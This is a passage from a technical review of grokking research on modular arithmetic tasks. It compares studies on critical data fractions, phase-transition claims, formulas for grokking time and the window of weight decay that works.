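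A change that gets steeper with size may still be a smooth crossover, which stays gradual however large the sample becomes, rather than a phase transition. To distinguish the two, Bi and colleagues computed a susceptibility for each cell, defined as the variance of m across the 50 seeds multiplied by the number of seeds. The susceptibility peaks near the border, and the peak keeps growing with size at a phase transition but levels off in a crossover. They fitted the peak heights with a power of p, which grows without limit, and with 1 − e^(−bp), which levels off.

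They compared the two fits by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes adjustable numbers. The power law scored better by 11.4 points in the first sweep and 16.8 in the second. Both formulas have two adjustable numbers, so the difference comes entirely from the fit. With one peak per prime, these differences mean that the squared error of the power law was about 2.4 times smaller in the first sweep and about 16 times smaller in the second.

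That is decent evidence against one particular crossover. But the flattening curve can never rise faster than in proportion to p, so a peak that rose steeply at first and levelled off beyond p = 397 would also fit it badly. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested against only a simple alternative. Their largest prime is less than eight times their smallest. Their estimate of one critical exponent, a number that describes how fast a quantity changes near a transition, ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which pair of sizes they used.

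### Why the order of the transition stays open

Physicists also distinguish first-order transitions from continuous ones. In a first-order transition, such as melting, two phases exist side by side at the transition point. In a continuous transition, such as a magnet losing its magnetization as it heats up, the system changes gradually from one phase to the other. A deep negative dip in U that persists at large sizes suggests a first-order transition.

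Bi and colleagues extrapolated the lowest value of U to infinite p. The first sweep gave 0.001 ± 0.157, which suggests a continuous transition, and the second gave −0.67 ± 0.11, which suggests a first-order one. But a first-order transition should also split the seeds near the border into two groups, one with low m and one with high m, and at the two largest primes they found only a single peak. They conclude that the order of the transition is unresolved.

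A few unusual seeds might explain the mismatch. If 45 of 50 runs ended with m at 0.5 and the other five at 5, U would be about −1.8. One of the two tests for separate groups requires a balanced number of runs on each side of the gap, so it would not detect five outlying runs out of 50. A few early or late runs are to be expected near a border when training has a fixed stopping point.

Other papers use the language of phase transitions for a different event, the moment during training when a network generalizes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, trained 30 two-layer networks on half of the addition table mod 97. All 30 reached 99% held-out accuracy between epochs 170 and 182. They treat the training epoch as analogous to temperature, weight decay to an external magnetic field, and the sum of the squared weights to magnetization.

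Chen and colleagues then applied the renormalization group, a method from physics that merges neighbouring parts of a system into blocks and tracks how the interactions change with scale. Units in a neural network have no positions, so they ordered the 500 hidden units by how strongly they interact and merged neighbours into 250 pairs. The resulting critical exponents agree within 1 to 10% with the ones they measured directly. This may be a useful description of how a run unfolds, but they kept both the data fraction and the modulus fixed, so it doesn't show where the data border lies. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) does apply finite-size scaling, but over the width of the hidden layer, and its transition also happens during training.

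### The same table with more steps

Networks can generalize from much less than 40% of the data, which is a bigger problem for a critical fraction of 0.4. Manir and Rupa trained all their networks on 20% of the addition table mod 97. Their two-layer perceptrons, described earlier, generalized in four of five seeds. They also trained five one-layer transformers and five wider four-layer perceptrons for up to 600,000 steps. All ten generalized, the transformers after 32,000 to 80,000 steps and the four-layer perceptrons after 42,000 to 56,000.

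If Manir and Rupa had stopped at 40,000 steps, as Bi and colleagues did, five of their fifteen runs would have generalized instead of fourteen. Those five were three two-layer perceptrons and two transformers; none of the four-layer perceptrons had generalized by then. The two researchers would have concluded that a data fraction of 20% is below the critical fraction, or at best on the border.

The modulus doesn't explain the difference. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) reports delayed generalization at a data fraction of 0.2 in both a transformer and a perceptron at p = 197, well inside the range of moduli that Bi and colleagues studied.

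The range is even wider for addition mod 113. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reports that a one-layer transformer groks at fractions of 0.3 to 0.5 and generalizes immediately from 0.6 upwards. At 0.1 and 0.2, the network had not generalized after 40,000 epochs. But in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on the same task for far longer, with only 1,532 examples, 12% of the table. Held-out accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%.

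| Study | Modulus | Length of training | Data fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* | 113 | 40,000 epochs | generalizes at 0.3, not at 0.2 |
| Bi and colleagues | 53 to 397 | 40,000 steps | border at about 0.39 to 0.42 |
| Manir and Rupa | 97 | 400,000 to 600,000 steps | 14 of the 15 runs above generalize at 0.2 |
| Varma and colleagues | 113 | about 18 million epochs | one run generalizes at 0.12 |

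So the border depends heavily on the step budget. The set-up matters too, since the first two rows have similar budgets but different borders, though Bi and colleagues also used a different method to locate theirs. A short budget can make a border look sharper than it is. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) describes a critical size for modular addition, below which the network only memorizes, and reports that networks at that size generalize in about 3,500 steps. If generalization keeps slowing as the data shrinks, a slowest time of about 3,500 steps suggests that the sizes were widely spaced or that the runs below the border ended too early.

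This also limits what can be concluded from the physics. A phase is defined by the state a system eventually settles into, as water kept below freezing ends up solid. Many runs at a fraction of 0.2 or 0.3 have not settled by step 40,000. Bi and colleagues describe their average over the last 1,000 steps as a measurement of the final regime, but a network that would generalize at step 76,000 is only about halfway there when they measure it. They have shown that the border at 40,000 steps sharpens with p as a phase transition would. Repeating even part of the sweep with ten times as many steps would show whether the crossing stays at the same data fraction.

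### A critical size that doesn't depend on patience

Varma and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, argue that below some data fraction more training never helps a network generalize, at least when training uses weight decay. They think of a trained network as containing two mechanisms, or circuits, one that memorizes the training examples and one that computes the answer. Both can fit the training set, but weight decay penalizes large weights, so long training favours the circuit that gives more confident answers with weights of the same size. They call this circuit more efficient.

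A memorizing circuit has to store every additional example, so its efficiency falls as the training set grows. A generalizing circuit already gets the new example right, so its efficiency stays the same. With few examples, memorizing is more efficient. The critical dataset size is the number of examples at which the two circuits are equally efficient. If the argument holds, this size shouldn't depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some, because weight decay penalizes the weights of both circuits alike.

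Varma and colleagues first checked the premise on addition mod 113, which has 12,769 pairs. They trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorized. To get networks that mostly computed the answers, they trained others on large fractions of the addition table and kept those whose outputs came almost entirely from the known solution for modular addition, which adds numbers by rotating around a circle. With a larger training set, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, but the generalizing networks did not. Circuit efficiency varied a lot between seeds.

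A test called ungrokking starts with a network trained on the whole table until its accuracy is perfect, then continues training it on only a small part of the table. If memorizing is more efficient at that size, the network should lose its ability to generalize, even though it gets no new or conflicting examples. Below a certain size, accuracy on the rest of the table did fall close to zero, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. The test was repeated on nine other tasks, with 100,000 further steps for each run, and for most of them this size again didn't change with weight decay.

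An ungrokking experiment starts with a network that already generalizes. The experimenter only has to check whether it keeps generalizing, instead of waiting possibly millions of steps for it to find the generalizing solution.

Varma and colleagues also looked for networks that stay between memorizing and generalizing because their two circuits are about equally efficient. They trained ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six of the 200 runs ended with middling held-out accuracy, which they call semi-grokking. Many others stayed at a middling level for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. They guess that many of the semi-grokking runs would also have generalized fully with more time, so whether a run counts as semi-grokking may depend on when it stops.

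Their results also undercut the idea of a single critical size. In ungrokking, networks settled at about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples (6 to 8% of the table), but a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 (16%) to reach the same accuracy. If only efficiency mattered, the starting point would make no difference. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the initial weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds.

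Bi and colleagues mapped data fraction against weight decay at p = 113 and found that the border of the grokking region shifted with weight decay. I don't think this contradicts the finding that the smallest data fraction is independent of weight decay. Varma and colleagues mostly measured which solution a network keeps, while Bi and colleagues measured which one it reaches within 40,000 steps. Stronger weight decay can bring a slow run to its solution within that limit without changing where it would end up. The border on a published map nearly always shows what networks reach within a limited number of steps.

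The efficiency argument relies on weight decay, yet networks also grok without it, which Varma and colleagues call the argument's biggest limitation. They suspect that gradient descent itself is mildly biased toward efficient circuits. If so, there would be a critical dataset size without weight decay too, but their experiments don't test that.

### Fraction or number

At a fixed data fraction, a network sees more examples of each answer when the modulus p is larger. The table has p² pairs and p answers, so training on 40% of it gives about 39 examples per answer at p = 97 and about 159 at p = 397. It would be odd if a network needed four times as many examples of each answer only because there are more answers.

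Yuandong Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, argues that the number of examples needed grows much more slowly than the table. The proof covers two-layer networks with a squared activation. In this account, the output layer first memorizes the training data using the hidden units' random features. The error signal that then reaches the hidden units pushes each of them uphill on a landscape whose shape depends on the training data. When the whole table is in training and the modulus is odd, every peak of that landscape is a wave of a single frequency, the kind of feature that solves modular addition. Removing examples deforms the landscape, but Tian proves that a random sample of about p log p examples is enough, with high probability, to keep the useful peaks.

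That is a fraction (log p)/p of the table, which falls about threefold between p = 97 and p = 397. If the border were 0.4 at p = 97, it would be about 0.13 at p = 397.

The theorem gives a sufficient number of examples but doesn't prove that networks fail with fewer. Because it leaves out a constant factor, it predicts how the critical fraction changes with the modulus, but not its value. It also covers only whether the right peaks exist, not whether a network reaches them within a given number of steps. Tian tested the prediction with 2,048 hidden units and 20 seeds, for prime and composite moduli and for some other groups. The fraction needed to generalize fell as the modulus grew and followed the (log p)/p curve closely.

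Near the critical data fraction, the learning rate could decide whether a network generalized. When trained with Adam on 20% of the table for addition mod 127, networks found the generalizing features at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but not at 0.005. This is another reason to doubt that the task alone sets the critical fraction.

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, derive a different rate. Early in training, when the weights have barely moved, a wide network behaves like a simpler method called a kernel predictor. They prove that a kernel predictor that treats all the symbols alike needs at least a constant fraction of all the pairs to generalize on modular addition, however large p is. For two-layer networks that have left this regime and kept their largest weight small, they prove that about p^(5/3) examples are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. This number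 is a fraction of the pairs that falls as p^(−1/3), or by a factor of 1.6 between p = 97 and p = 397, and their experiments on two-layer networks support that rate. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) also reports that the critical fraction falls as p grows, and that it depends on how the experimenter samples the training pairs.

In two proofs and three sets of experiments, the fraction falls as p grows, but Bi and colleagues find it constant. Their first sweep could have detected a fall as steep as Tian's. If the border followed (log p)/p and was 0.4 at p = 97, it would be 0.19 at p = 251, and their grid went down to 0.15. Their second sweep couldn't have detected such a fall, because its smallest fraction was 0.36.

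The fixed training budget may account for at least part of the disagreement. At a data fraction of 0.4, 40,000 minibatches of 512 take a network through the training set more than 13,000 times at p = 53 but only about 320 times at p = 397. If a network has to see each example many times before it generalizes, this schedule puts larger moduli at a disadvantage and could keep the border from falling as p grows. The network's width may also contribute. Bi and colleagues kept it at 128 and caution that this might be too small for far larger moduli. Their networks were also deeper than the two-layer ones in the proofs.

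*Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) separates the effect of the data fraction from that of the number of examples more directly. It keeps only one order of each pair, so no held-out pair appears in training in reverse order. At p = 53 and a fraction of 0.5, or about 13 examples per answer, held-out accuracy peaked at 85%. Raising p to 75 at the same fraction gave about 18 examples per answer, and accuracy rose substantially but not to 100%. Raising the fraction to 0.8 at p = 53 gave about 21 examples per answer, and the network generalized. In these three runs, performance followed the number of examples per answer rather than the fraction. However, the experiment covers only three settings, and the modulus changed along with the data.

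*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, by Yoshiyuki Ootani, approaches the question from the other side. It varies the number of answers while the number of possible inputs stays the same. The inputs are always digits from 0 to 9, so a task with four inputs has 10,000 possible examples whatever the modulus. A run counts as a success if its best held-out accuracy reaches 70%. With ab + cd as the task, the smallest fraction that worked rose with the modulus:

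| Task | 5% of inputs | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab + cd, mod 7 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| ab + cd, mod 9 | not run | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| ab + cd, mod 10 | not run | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| (a + b)(c + d), mod 10 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

This is compatible with Tian's result that a larger modulus needs a smaller fraction, though the two look like opposites. In the usual experiment the table grows with the square of the modulus, so a fixed fraction contains more examples per answer at a larger modulus. Here the table stays the same size, so a fixed fraction contains fewer examples per answer as the number of answers grows.

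With only three to five seeds per cell, the thresholds are rough, and Ootani calls two of them provisional. A follow-up with ten seeds supports the main pattern. With 2,000 training examples, both the ab + cd task and the (a + b)(c + d) task succeeded in 10 of 10 runs for modulus 8. For modulus 10, ab + cd succeeded in only 4 of 10 runs and (a + b)(c + d) in only 3. With 3,000 examples, at least 9 of 10 runs succeeded in every case.

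Ootani concludes that the threshold depends on the number of answers and not on the number of possible inputs, but the first claim is better supported than the second. In a further sweep on ab + c, which has 1,000 possible inputs, 3 of 10 runs succeeded for modulus 10 at a fraction of 0.6, or 600 examples. The ab + cd task, which has ten times as many possible inputs, had a similar success rate at a fraction of 0.2, or 2,000 examples. The larger input set therefore needed a smaller fraction but more examples, though the task also changed. The pattern also broke down at lower fractions. With 30% of the inputs to ab + c, none of ten runs succeeded for modulus 5 and all ten did for modulus 6. Ootani attributes this to moduli that divide ten evenly, which give the digits extra structure.

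The sweeps also show that a failure caused by too little data can easily be blamed on the size of the network. Ootani's 12,000-weight transformer failed in all ten seeds when trained on about 8% of the inputs to ab + cd mod 10, but it learned the task almost perfectly when trained on 40%.

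## How grokking time falls as the data fraction rises

Networks trained on less data take longer to generalize, so training for longer can move the border of generalization to a lower data fraction. How far it moves depends on how steeply the grokking time rises as the data fraction falls. Researchers have proposed three formulas for this relationship: a power law, an exponential, and a function that goes to infinity at a critical data fraction.

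### Three curves and their predictions

With T for the grokking time and D for the data fraction, the formulas are

$$\text{power law: } T = C\,D^{-a} \qquad \text{exponential: } T = B\,e^{-kD} \qquad \text{divergence: } T = \frac{A}{(D-D_c)^{g}}$$

Here D_c is the critical data fraction, and the other letters are positive constants that a researcher fits to the measured times.

Under the power law, halving the data fraction D multiplies the grokking time by the same factor whether D goes from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.4 to 0.2. The curve is fairly flat at high fractions, where one percentage point is a small share of the data. Under the exponential, each percentage point of data removed multiplies the time by the same factor, whether D is near 0.9 or 0.3. Neither curve has a border below which the network never generalizes. Under the divergence, the time grows without limit as D approaches D_c,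 and at or below D_c the network does not generalize however long it trains.

These differences matter a lot near the border. Suppose a network needs a data fraction of at least 0.3 to generalize within a given number of steps, and the experimenter then allows ten times as many. Under a power law with an exponent of 2, the minimum fraction would fall to about 0.1. Under an exponential in which each lost percentage point adds 45% to the time, it would fall by only about six points, to about 0.24. Under a divergence with g = 1, it would fall nine tenths of the way to D_c.

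### A rate that falls to zero

The case for a divergence comes from Liu and colleagues and their toy model, in which the codes of the numbers 0 to 9 have to become evenly spaced before the decoder can answer held-out sums. They leave the decoder out and assume that the codes slide downhill on a simplified loss. For every two training pairs with the same sum, such as 3 + 5 and 2 + 6, this loss measures how far apart the two sums of codes are:

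$$\ell = \frac{1}{Z\,|P|}\sum_{(i,j,m,n)\in P}\left(E_i+E_j-E_m-E_n\right)^2$$

P is the set of such matches in the training data, |P| is their number, and Z is the sum of the squared codes, which doesn't change as the codes move.

Because the loss is quadratic, the movement of the codes splits into ten independent patterns, and each one fades at its own constant rate:

$$R(t) = \sum_i a_i\,v_i\,e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

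R is the list of codes, v_i is a pattern, a_i is its size at the start and λ_i is its rate. (These rates have nothing to do with the λ of weight decay.) Two of the rates are always zero, because the starting point and the spacing of the codes are free. The next smallest rate, λ₃, belongs to the slowest pattern that still has to disappear. This pattern shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, in

$$n = \frac{1}{\lambda_3\,\eta}$$

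steps, where η is the learning rate of the codes. In the example that Liu and colleagues plot, the codes needed about three times this many steps to line up, by which point the slowest pattern has shrunk to about 5% of its original size.

Below a data fraction of about 0.4, λ₃ is zero with high probability. When λ₃ is zero, some unevenness in the codes never fades, so the predicted grokking time is infinite. Above 0.4, λ₃ rises on average with the amount of data, so the predicted time falls. Real networks trained at η = 0.001 showed the same downward trend but took different numbers of steps, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the simplified loss.

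In a table this small, though, the theory predicts that the typical time jumps from a finite number to infinity rather than climbing smoothly. With only 55 pairs, the number of possible training sets is finite, so for each one λ₃ is either exactly zero or at least some positive minimum. As D falls, a growing share of random training sets can never fix the line, until the typical time becomes infinite. The formula with D_c above is only the simplest curve with a similar border, and Liu and colleagues don't propose it.

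Since λ₃ depends on which pairs are in the training set, two networks with the same data fraction can take very different times to grok. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (2022) derives a probability distribution of grokking times from the random initial weights in a simplified model.

### A random search that more data shortens

The argument for an exponential relationship comes from chemistry. In *How to explain grokking*, Kozyrev (2024) considers a network with far more weights than it needs to fit its training data. Many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, forming a region of zero loss. The gradient is also zero there, so only the noise of training moves the weights. They wander at random until they reach the part of the region where the network also gets held-out examples right.

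Eyring's formula, from the theory of reaction rates, gives the rate at which a randomly jostled system passes from one region to another. The loss is zero in both regions here, so the rate depends only on their volumes:

$$\frac{1}{T} \propto \frac{V_{\text{target}}}{V_{\text{start}}}$$

A new training example rules out part of the starting region but leaves the target almost unchanged, because a network that has learned the rule already gets the new example right. Kozyrev assumes that each example removes the same percentage of the remaining volume. Under this assumption, the starting region, and with it the grokking time, shrinks exponentially as the training set grows.

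This assumption is hard to check, and Kozyrev supports it only with an idealized example in which each new condition cuts down one side of a many-dimensional cube. The picture leaves out weight decay, which pushes the weights steadily in one direction instead of letting them wander. It also predicts that the grokking time is about the square of the memorization time, because a random walk covers a distance proportional to the square root of the number of steps. This matches Power and colleagues' division run without weight decay, which took about 1,000 steps to memorize and about a million to generalize. But Kozyrev devised the picture to explain that run, so the match is weak support.

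Kozyrev, Lopatin and Pechen (2026), in *Generalization in Learning*, repeat the argument. They point out that the grokking times of Power and colleagues lie roughly on a straight line when the time axis is logarithmic, as an exponential requires. The same three researchers, as Lopatin, Kozyrev and Pechen (2026), in *Predator-Prey Model*, then ran their own test. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition mod 139 with training sets of different sizes, starting from the same initial network each time, and recorded the step at which held-out accuracy reached 95%. Their largest training set was half the table. With b for the size of the training set as a share of that half, they report

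$$T \sim B\,e^{-b/s}$$

where B and s are constants they leave unspecified. Since b is twice the data fraction, this is the exponential law with k = 2/s.

Lopatin and colleagues report that the points fit a straight line well, but they didn't try other shapes, and their test stops at a data fraction of 0.5. Many curves look straight over a limited range. Their paper mainly introduces a faster optimizer that trains two interacting copies of a network, one of which follows the other. With the fastest version of that optimizer, they could not find an explicit dependence of grokking time on the size of the training set. The exponential dependence may therefore come from AdamW as much as from the task.

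### 384 settings and one formula

The largest test of a power law, in Kataria's *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), covers 384 settings. Kataria trained perceptrons with two hidden layers on addition mod 113 and division mod 97. For each task, the grid combined three widths (128, 256 and 512 units), four data fractions (0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.97), four learning rates from 0.001 to 0.03 and four weight decays from 0.1 to 3. Each setting had one seed and ran for up to 150,000 steps of full-batch AdamW. The grokking time was the first step with held-out accuracy above 95%.

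Training diverged in 28 of the 384 runs, at high learning rates with low weight decay. Of the 356 runs that completed, 297 generalized within the budget. Kataria calls all 297 grokked, but the gap between memorizing and generalizing ranged from 100 steps to more than 100,000. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, the runs with the shortest gaps count as comprehension rather than grokking.

Kataria then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the grokking time, with the logarithms of the four settings as inputs. In the original units, the result is

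$$T \propto H^{-0.27}\,D^{-2.04}\,\eta^{-0.50}\,\lambda^{-0.64}$$

where H is the width and λ is weight decay again. Its R², the share of the variation in log T that the formula reproduces, is 0.732. Doubling the data fraction makes a network generalize about four times sooner, while doubling the width speeds it up by a factor of only 1.2.

Kataria concludes that data matters far more than the size of the network. That is right for these experiments, but comparing exponents exaggerates the lead of data over the other settings. An exponent measures the effect of a doubling, and a data fraction of 0.3 can't even double twice before it exceeds 1. Weight decay and learning rate each vary by a factor of 30 in this grid. The last row below applies the formula to the full range of each setting:

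| | Width | Data fraction | Learning rate | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | −0.27 ± 0.10 | −2.04 ± 0.12 | −0.50 ± 0.04 | −0.64 ± 0.05 |
| Rank correlation with grokking time | −0.08 | −0.41 | −0.28 | −0.52 |
| Speed-up from lowest to highest value | 1.5 times | 11 times | 5.5 times | 9 times |

Over the whole grid, data fraction and weight decay affect grokking time by similar amounts. This helps explain why weight decay has the stronger rank correlation, which measures how consistently grokking time falls as a setting rises.

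#### Interactions

The formula treats the four settings as independent, so that more data brings the same speed-up at every learning rate. To relax this, Kataria added a term for each pair of settings and one for the task, which raised R² to 0.821. Four pairs had clear effects:

| Pair | Coefficient | What the sign implies as both settings rise |
|---|---|---|
| Data fraction and learning rate | +0.50 | each speeds up grokking less |
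| Width and learning rate | +0.35 | each speeds up grokking less |
| Data fraction and weight decay | +0.38 | each speeds up grokking less |
| Width and weight decay | −0.23 | each speeds up grokking more |

Kataria's explanations match the sign of the coefficient only for data fraction and weight decay, where plentiful data partly replaces strong regularization. For the other three pairs, the explanations contradict the signs. For example, Kataria writes that higher learning rates help more at high data fractions, but a positive coefficient in a formula for log T means they help less. Either the printed signs or the explanations contain a mistake.

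If the signs are right, the data exponent is steeper than 2 when learning rate and weight decay are low, and shallower when they are high. Data would then matter most in runs already slowed by low learning rate and weight decay.

#### How well the formula holds up

The data exponent is stable across operations and held-out cut-offs. It is −1.95 for addition alone and −2.12 for division alone. When Kataria raised the held-out cut-off from 85% to 99%, the exponent went from −2.15 to −1.88, and the number of runs counted as grokked fell from 301 to 287. The width exponent was less stable, falling to −0.19 at the 99% cut-off.

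Kataria's fit leaves out the 59 runs that didn't generalize within the step limit, which could bias the data exponent. Runs with little data are the most likely to hit the limit, and leaving out the slowest of them makes grokking at low data fractions look faster than it is and so flattens the fitted curve. The true exponent is probably steeper than −2.04.

Survival analysis can include such runs. Kataria fitted a Weibull accelerated failure time model to all 356 runs. For a censored run, the model uses only the fact that the network had not grokked by step 150,000. Its concordance index was 0.71, which means it ordered about 71% of comparable pairs of runs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Its shape parameter of 1.4 implies that a network that hasn't generalized yet becomes somewhat more likely to do so at each further step. Kataria reports that the coefficients have the same signs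 as in the original fit, which confirms the direction of each effect but not the value of 2.04.

To test the formula with interactions, Kataria removed all the runs at one value of a setting, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the grokking times of the removed runs. Typical predictions were off by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and the worst tenth by a factor of at least 2.5 to 3.4, depending on the setting. Predictions were least accurate when the removed runs shared a data fraction, with an R² of 0.67. The formula is accurate enough to distinguish a run that needs 2,000 steps from one that needs 50,000, but it is not much help in telling the three curves apart.

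### One point less data

Power and colleagues measured the curve where it is steepest. They used the permutation group S5 and their default settings, but raised the training limit to 500,000 steps to capture slow runs. They took the median time to reach 99% held-out accuracy over seven seeds. The median can be computed even if three of the seven runs never reach that accuracy.

Between data fractions of 0.25 and 0.30, removing one percentage point of data increased the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" describes this growth as exponential and reports a similar pattern on every task the networks learned. A percentage point is 144 examples, so on Kozyrev's account each extra example would shorten the search by about a quarter of one percent.

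Kataria's power law predicts a much smaller change. Lowering the data fraction from 0.30 to 0.29 multiplies the time by (0.30/0.29)^2.04, an increase of about 7%. The exponent would have to be between 10 and 12 to match the S5 figure there. Under Kataria's formula, lowering the fraction from 0.30 to 0.25 adds about 45%, which is the increase Power and colleagues measured for a drop of one percentage point.

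Power and colleagues used a transformer, minibatches, one learning rate and one weight decay, and a task in which order matters. Kataria used perceptrons and full batches, and averaged the exponent over 16 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, many of which led to much faster grokking than others. Any of these differences could change the slope, but the biggest is probably the range of data fractions. Kataria's were 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.97, and the last three are far above the range in which Power and colleagues saw the steep climb. The fitted exponent therefore mostly describes the gentle part of the curve and can't show how the curve behaves below 0.3.

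The table below compares the three formulas, each scaled to equal 1 at a data fraction of 0.3. The power law uses Kataria's exponent. The exponential uses k = 3.57, which makes it equal the power law at a data fraction of 0.97. The divergence uses a critical fraction of 0.2 and g = 1.

| Data fraction | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
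| Exponential | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Divergence | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

At the four fractions in Kataria's grid, the curves differ by a factor of at most 1.5, about the typical error of the fitted formula for a single run. Averaging over many runs could still distinguish them, but Kataria fits only the power law. At 0.21, which isn't in the grid, the curves differ by a factor of seven. Testing a few more fractions just above the border would therefore help more in determining the curve's shape than many extra runs at high fractions.

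Two earlier results on addition mod 113 offer a rough check at lower fractions. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* reports that a one-layer transformer generalizes within 40,000 epochs at a fraction of 0.3, while a run by Varma and colleagues at 0.12 took about 18 million. Grokking time therefore grew at least 450-fold as the fraction fell by 18 percentage points, or about 40% per point on average, which is close to the S5 figure. Kataria's exponent would give only a 6.5-fold increase. The two studies used different training recipes, and the slow result is a single run, so the close match may be luck. Still, a power law with an exponent of 2 seems much too shallow for transformers with little data.

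The measurements don't show whether the steep part is an exponential or the start of a divergence. In a divergence, each percentage point of data removed should increase the grokking time by a larger percentage than the one before. With g = 1, removing a point adds 20% when the network starts six points above the border and 100% when it starts two points above. Power and colleagues report a single range, 40 to 50% per point, for data fractions from 0.25 to 0.30. That favours an exponential over this simple divergence, though a rough summary of a few medians could hide some steepening.

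### Where the delay disappears

Grokking time can't keep falling exponentially at that rate, and the curve has to flatten well before the data fraction reaches 0.5. If the median S5 run took the full 500,000 steps at a fraction of 0.25, and each additional percentage point of data cut the time at the same rate, the median would fall to between 20 and 111 steps at 0.5. But Power and colleagues' networks needed 1,000 to 10,000 steps just to fit their training data.

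With more data, a network generalizes sooner and tends to memorize later, because there is more to memorize, so the delay between the two shrinks. Power and colleagues saw the memorization time generally fall as they removed data, while the grokking time rose steeply. Once the two times nearly coincide, a phase diagram shows comprehension instead of grokking. Manir and Rupa trained on only 20% of their table because with more data their networks generalized without the characteristic delay.

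Some of Kataria's settings at a data fraction of 0.97 are in this range. The three of these that Kataria repeated with other seeds had average grokking times of 350 to 1,060 steps. At this fraction, a network that only memorized the training pairs and used the fact that a + b = b + a would get about 96% of the held-out addition pairs right, enough to pass Kataria's 95% cut-off. Division has no such shortcut, and its exponent is slightly steeper than addition's, so the shortcut probably doesn't explain the fitted slope.

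Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured memorization time and generalization time separately. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on division, mostly at a data fraction of 0.5 and with ten seeds per setting. To time memorization alone, they also trained the networks on equally large sets of random answers, which have no rule to learn. Networks tended to generalize with no delay where generalizing took less time than memorizing random answers. Grokking in all ten seeds began near the network size at which the two times were equal, usually about a third below it.

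The memorization time depended mainly on how full the network was. Song and Ye define f as the number of bits needed to store the training answers divided by the number of bits the network can hold, and found

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12\,e^{11.1 f}$$

epochs. For a fixed network and modulus, f is proportional to the data fraction. A network that is 20% full at a fraction of 0.5 would be 28% full at 0.7, and by this formula it would take about 2.4 times as many epochs to memorize its data. In this account, a small network reaches comprehension at a lower data fraction than a large one, because it memorizes more slowly.

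Raising the modulus has the same effect as raising the data fraction, because it adds training examples even when the fraction is fixed. Song and Ye extrapolated from moduli between 97 and 139 and predicted that, with half the data used for training, no network of any size would grok in all ten seeds at moduli above about 168. They found no such network at 193, 197 or 199, but they found five cases at 173, 181 and 191, so the estimate is only approximate.

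## Weight decay: a window with two edges

Adding training data makes a network generalize sooner. Strengthening weight decay does too, but only up to a point, so the grok rate rises and then falls as weight decay grows. The strengths that work form a window with two edges. Below the lower edge, networks fit their training examples but don't generalize before training ends. Inside the window they generalize, after a long delay near the lower edge and with almost no delay when decay is stronger. Above the upper edge, they can't fit even the training examples.

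In the interactive Google article *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) show the whole sequence on a task simple enough to see what decay does to the weights. A small perceptron receives thirty random 1s and 0s and has to tell whether the first three contain an odd number of 1s. A network that memorizes its 1,200 training sequences uses all thirty digits, while one that has learned the rule uses only the first three.

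The experiment covered more than a thousand of these networks, nine for each combination of hyperparameters. With too little decay, the networks memorized the training sequences and never generalized. With more, they memorized first and generalized later, and held-out accuracy jumped when decay had removed the last weights attached to the distracting digits. With still more, the losses on training and held-out sequences fell together, a phase called comprehension. With too much decay, the networks learned nothing.

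They used L1 decay, an unusual kind that subtracts the same amount from every weight instead of the same proportion. Their values of λ therefore can't be compared with those in other studies, but the order of the four outcomes can.

### Why a penalty produces a window

*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, by Lucky Verma, contains a short argument for why there should be two edges. Suppose training minimizes

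$$J = L + \lambda\,\Omega$$

where L is the training loss and Ω is a measure of complexity, such as the size of the weights. Suppose also that the network can end up in one of three states. A memorizing network has the lowest loss ℓ_M and the highest complexity ω_M. A generalizing network has a loss ℓ_G that is as low or slightly higher, and a lower complexity ω_G. A collapsed network, which has given up on the task, has a high loss ℓ_C and the lowest complexity ω_C. Comparing J for each pair of neighbours gives two thresholds:

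$$\lambda_{\text{lower}} = \frac{\ell_G-\ell_M}{\omega_M-\omega_G} \qquad\qquad \lambda_{\text{upper}} = \frac{\ell_C-\ell_G}{\omega_G-\omega_C}$$

If the first is smaller than the second, the generalizing network has the lowest J for every λ between them.

The upper threshold can be understood by comparing total losses, meaning the prediction loss plus the weight penalty. A collapsed network that gives all 97 answers the same probability has a prediction loss of ln 97, or about 4.6, while a generalizing one has a prediction loss near zero. Collapse gives the lower total once shrinking the weights reduces the penalty by more than about 4.6.

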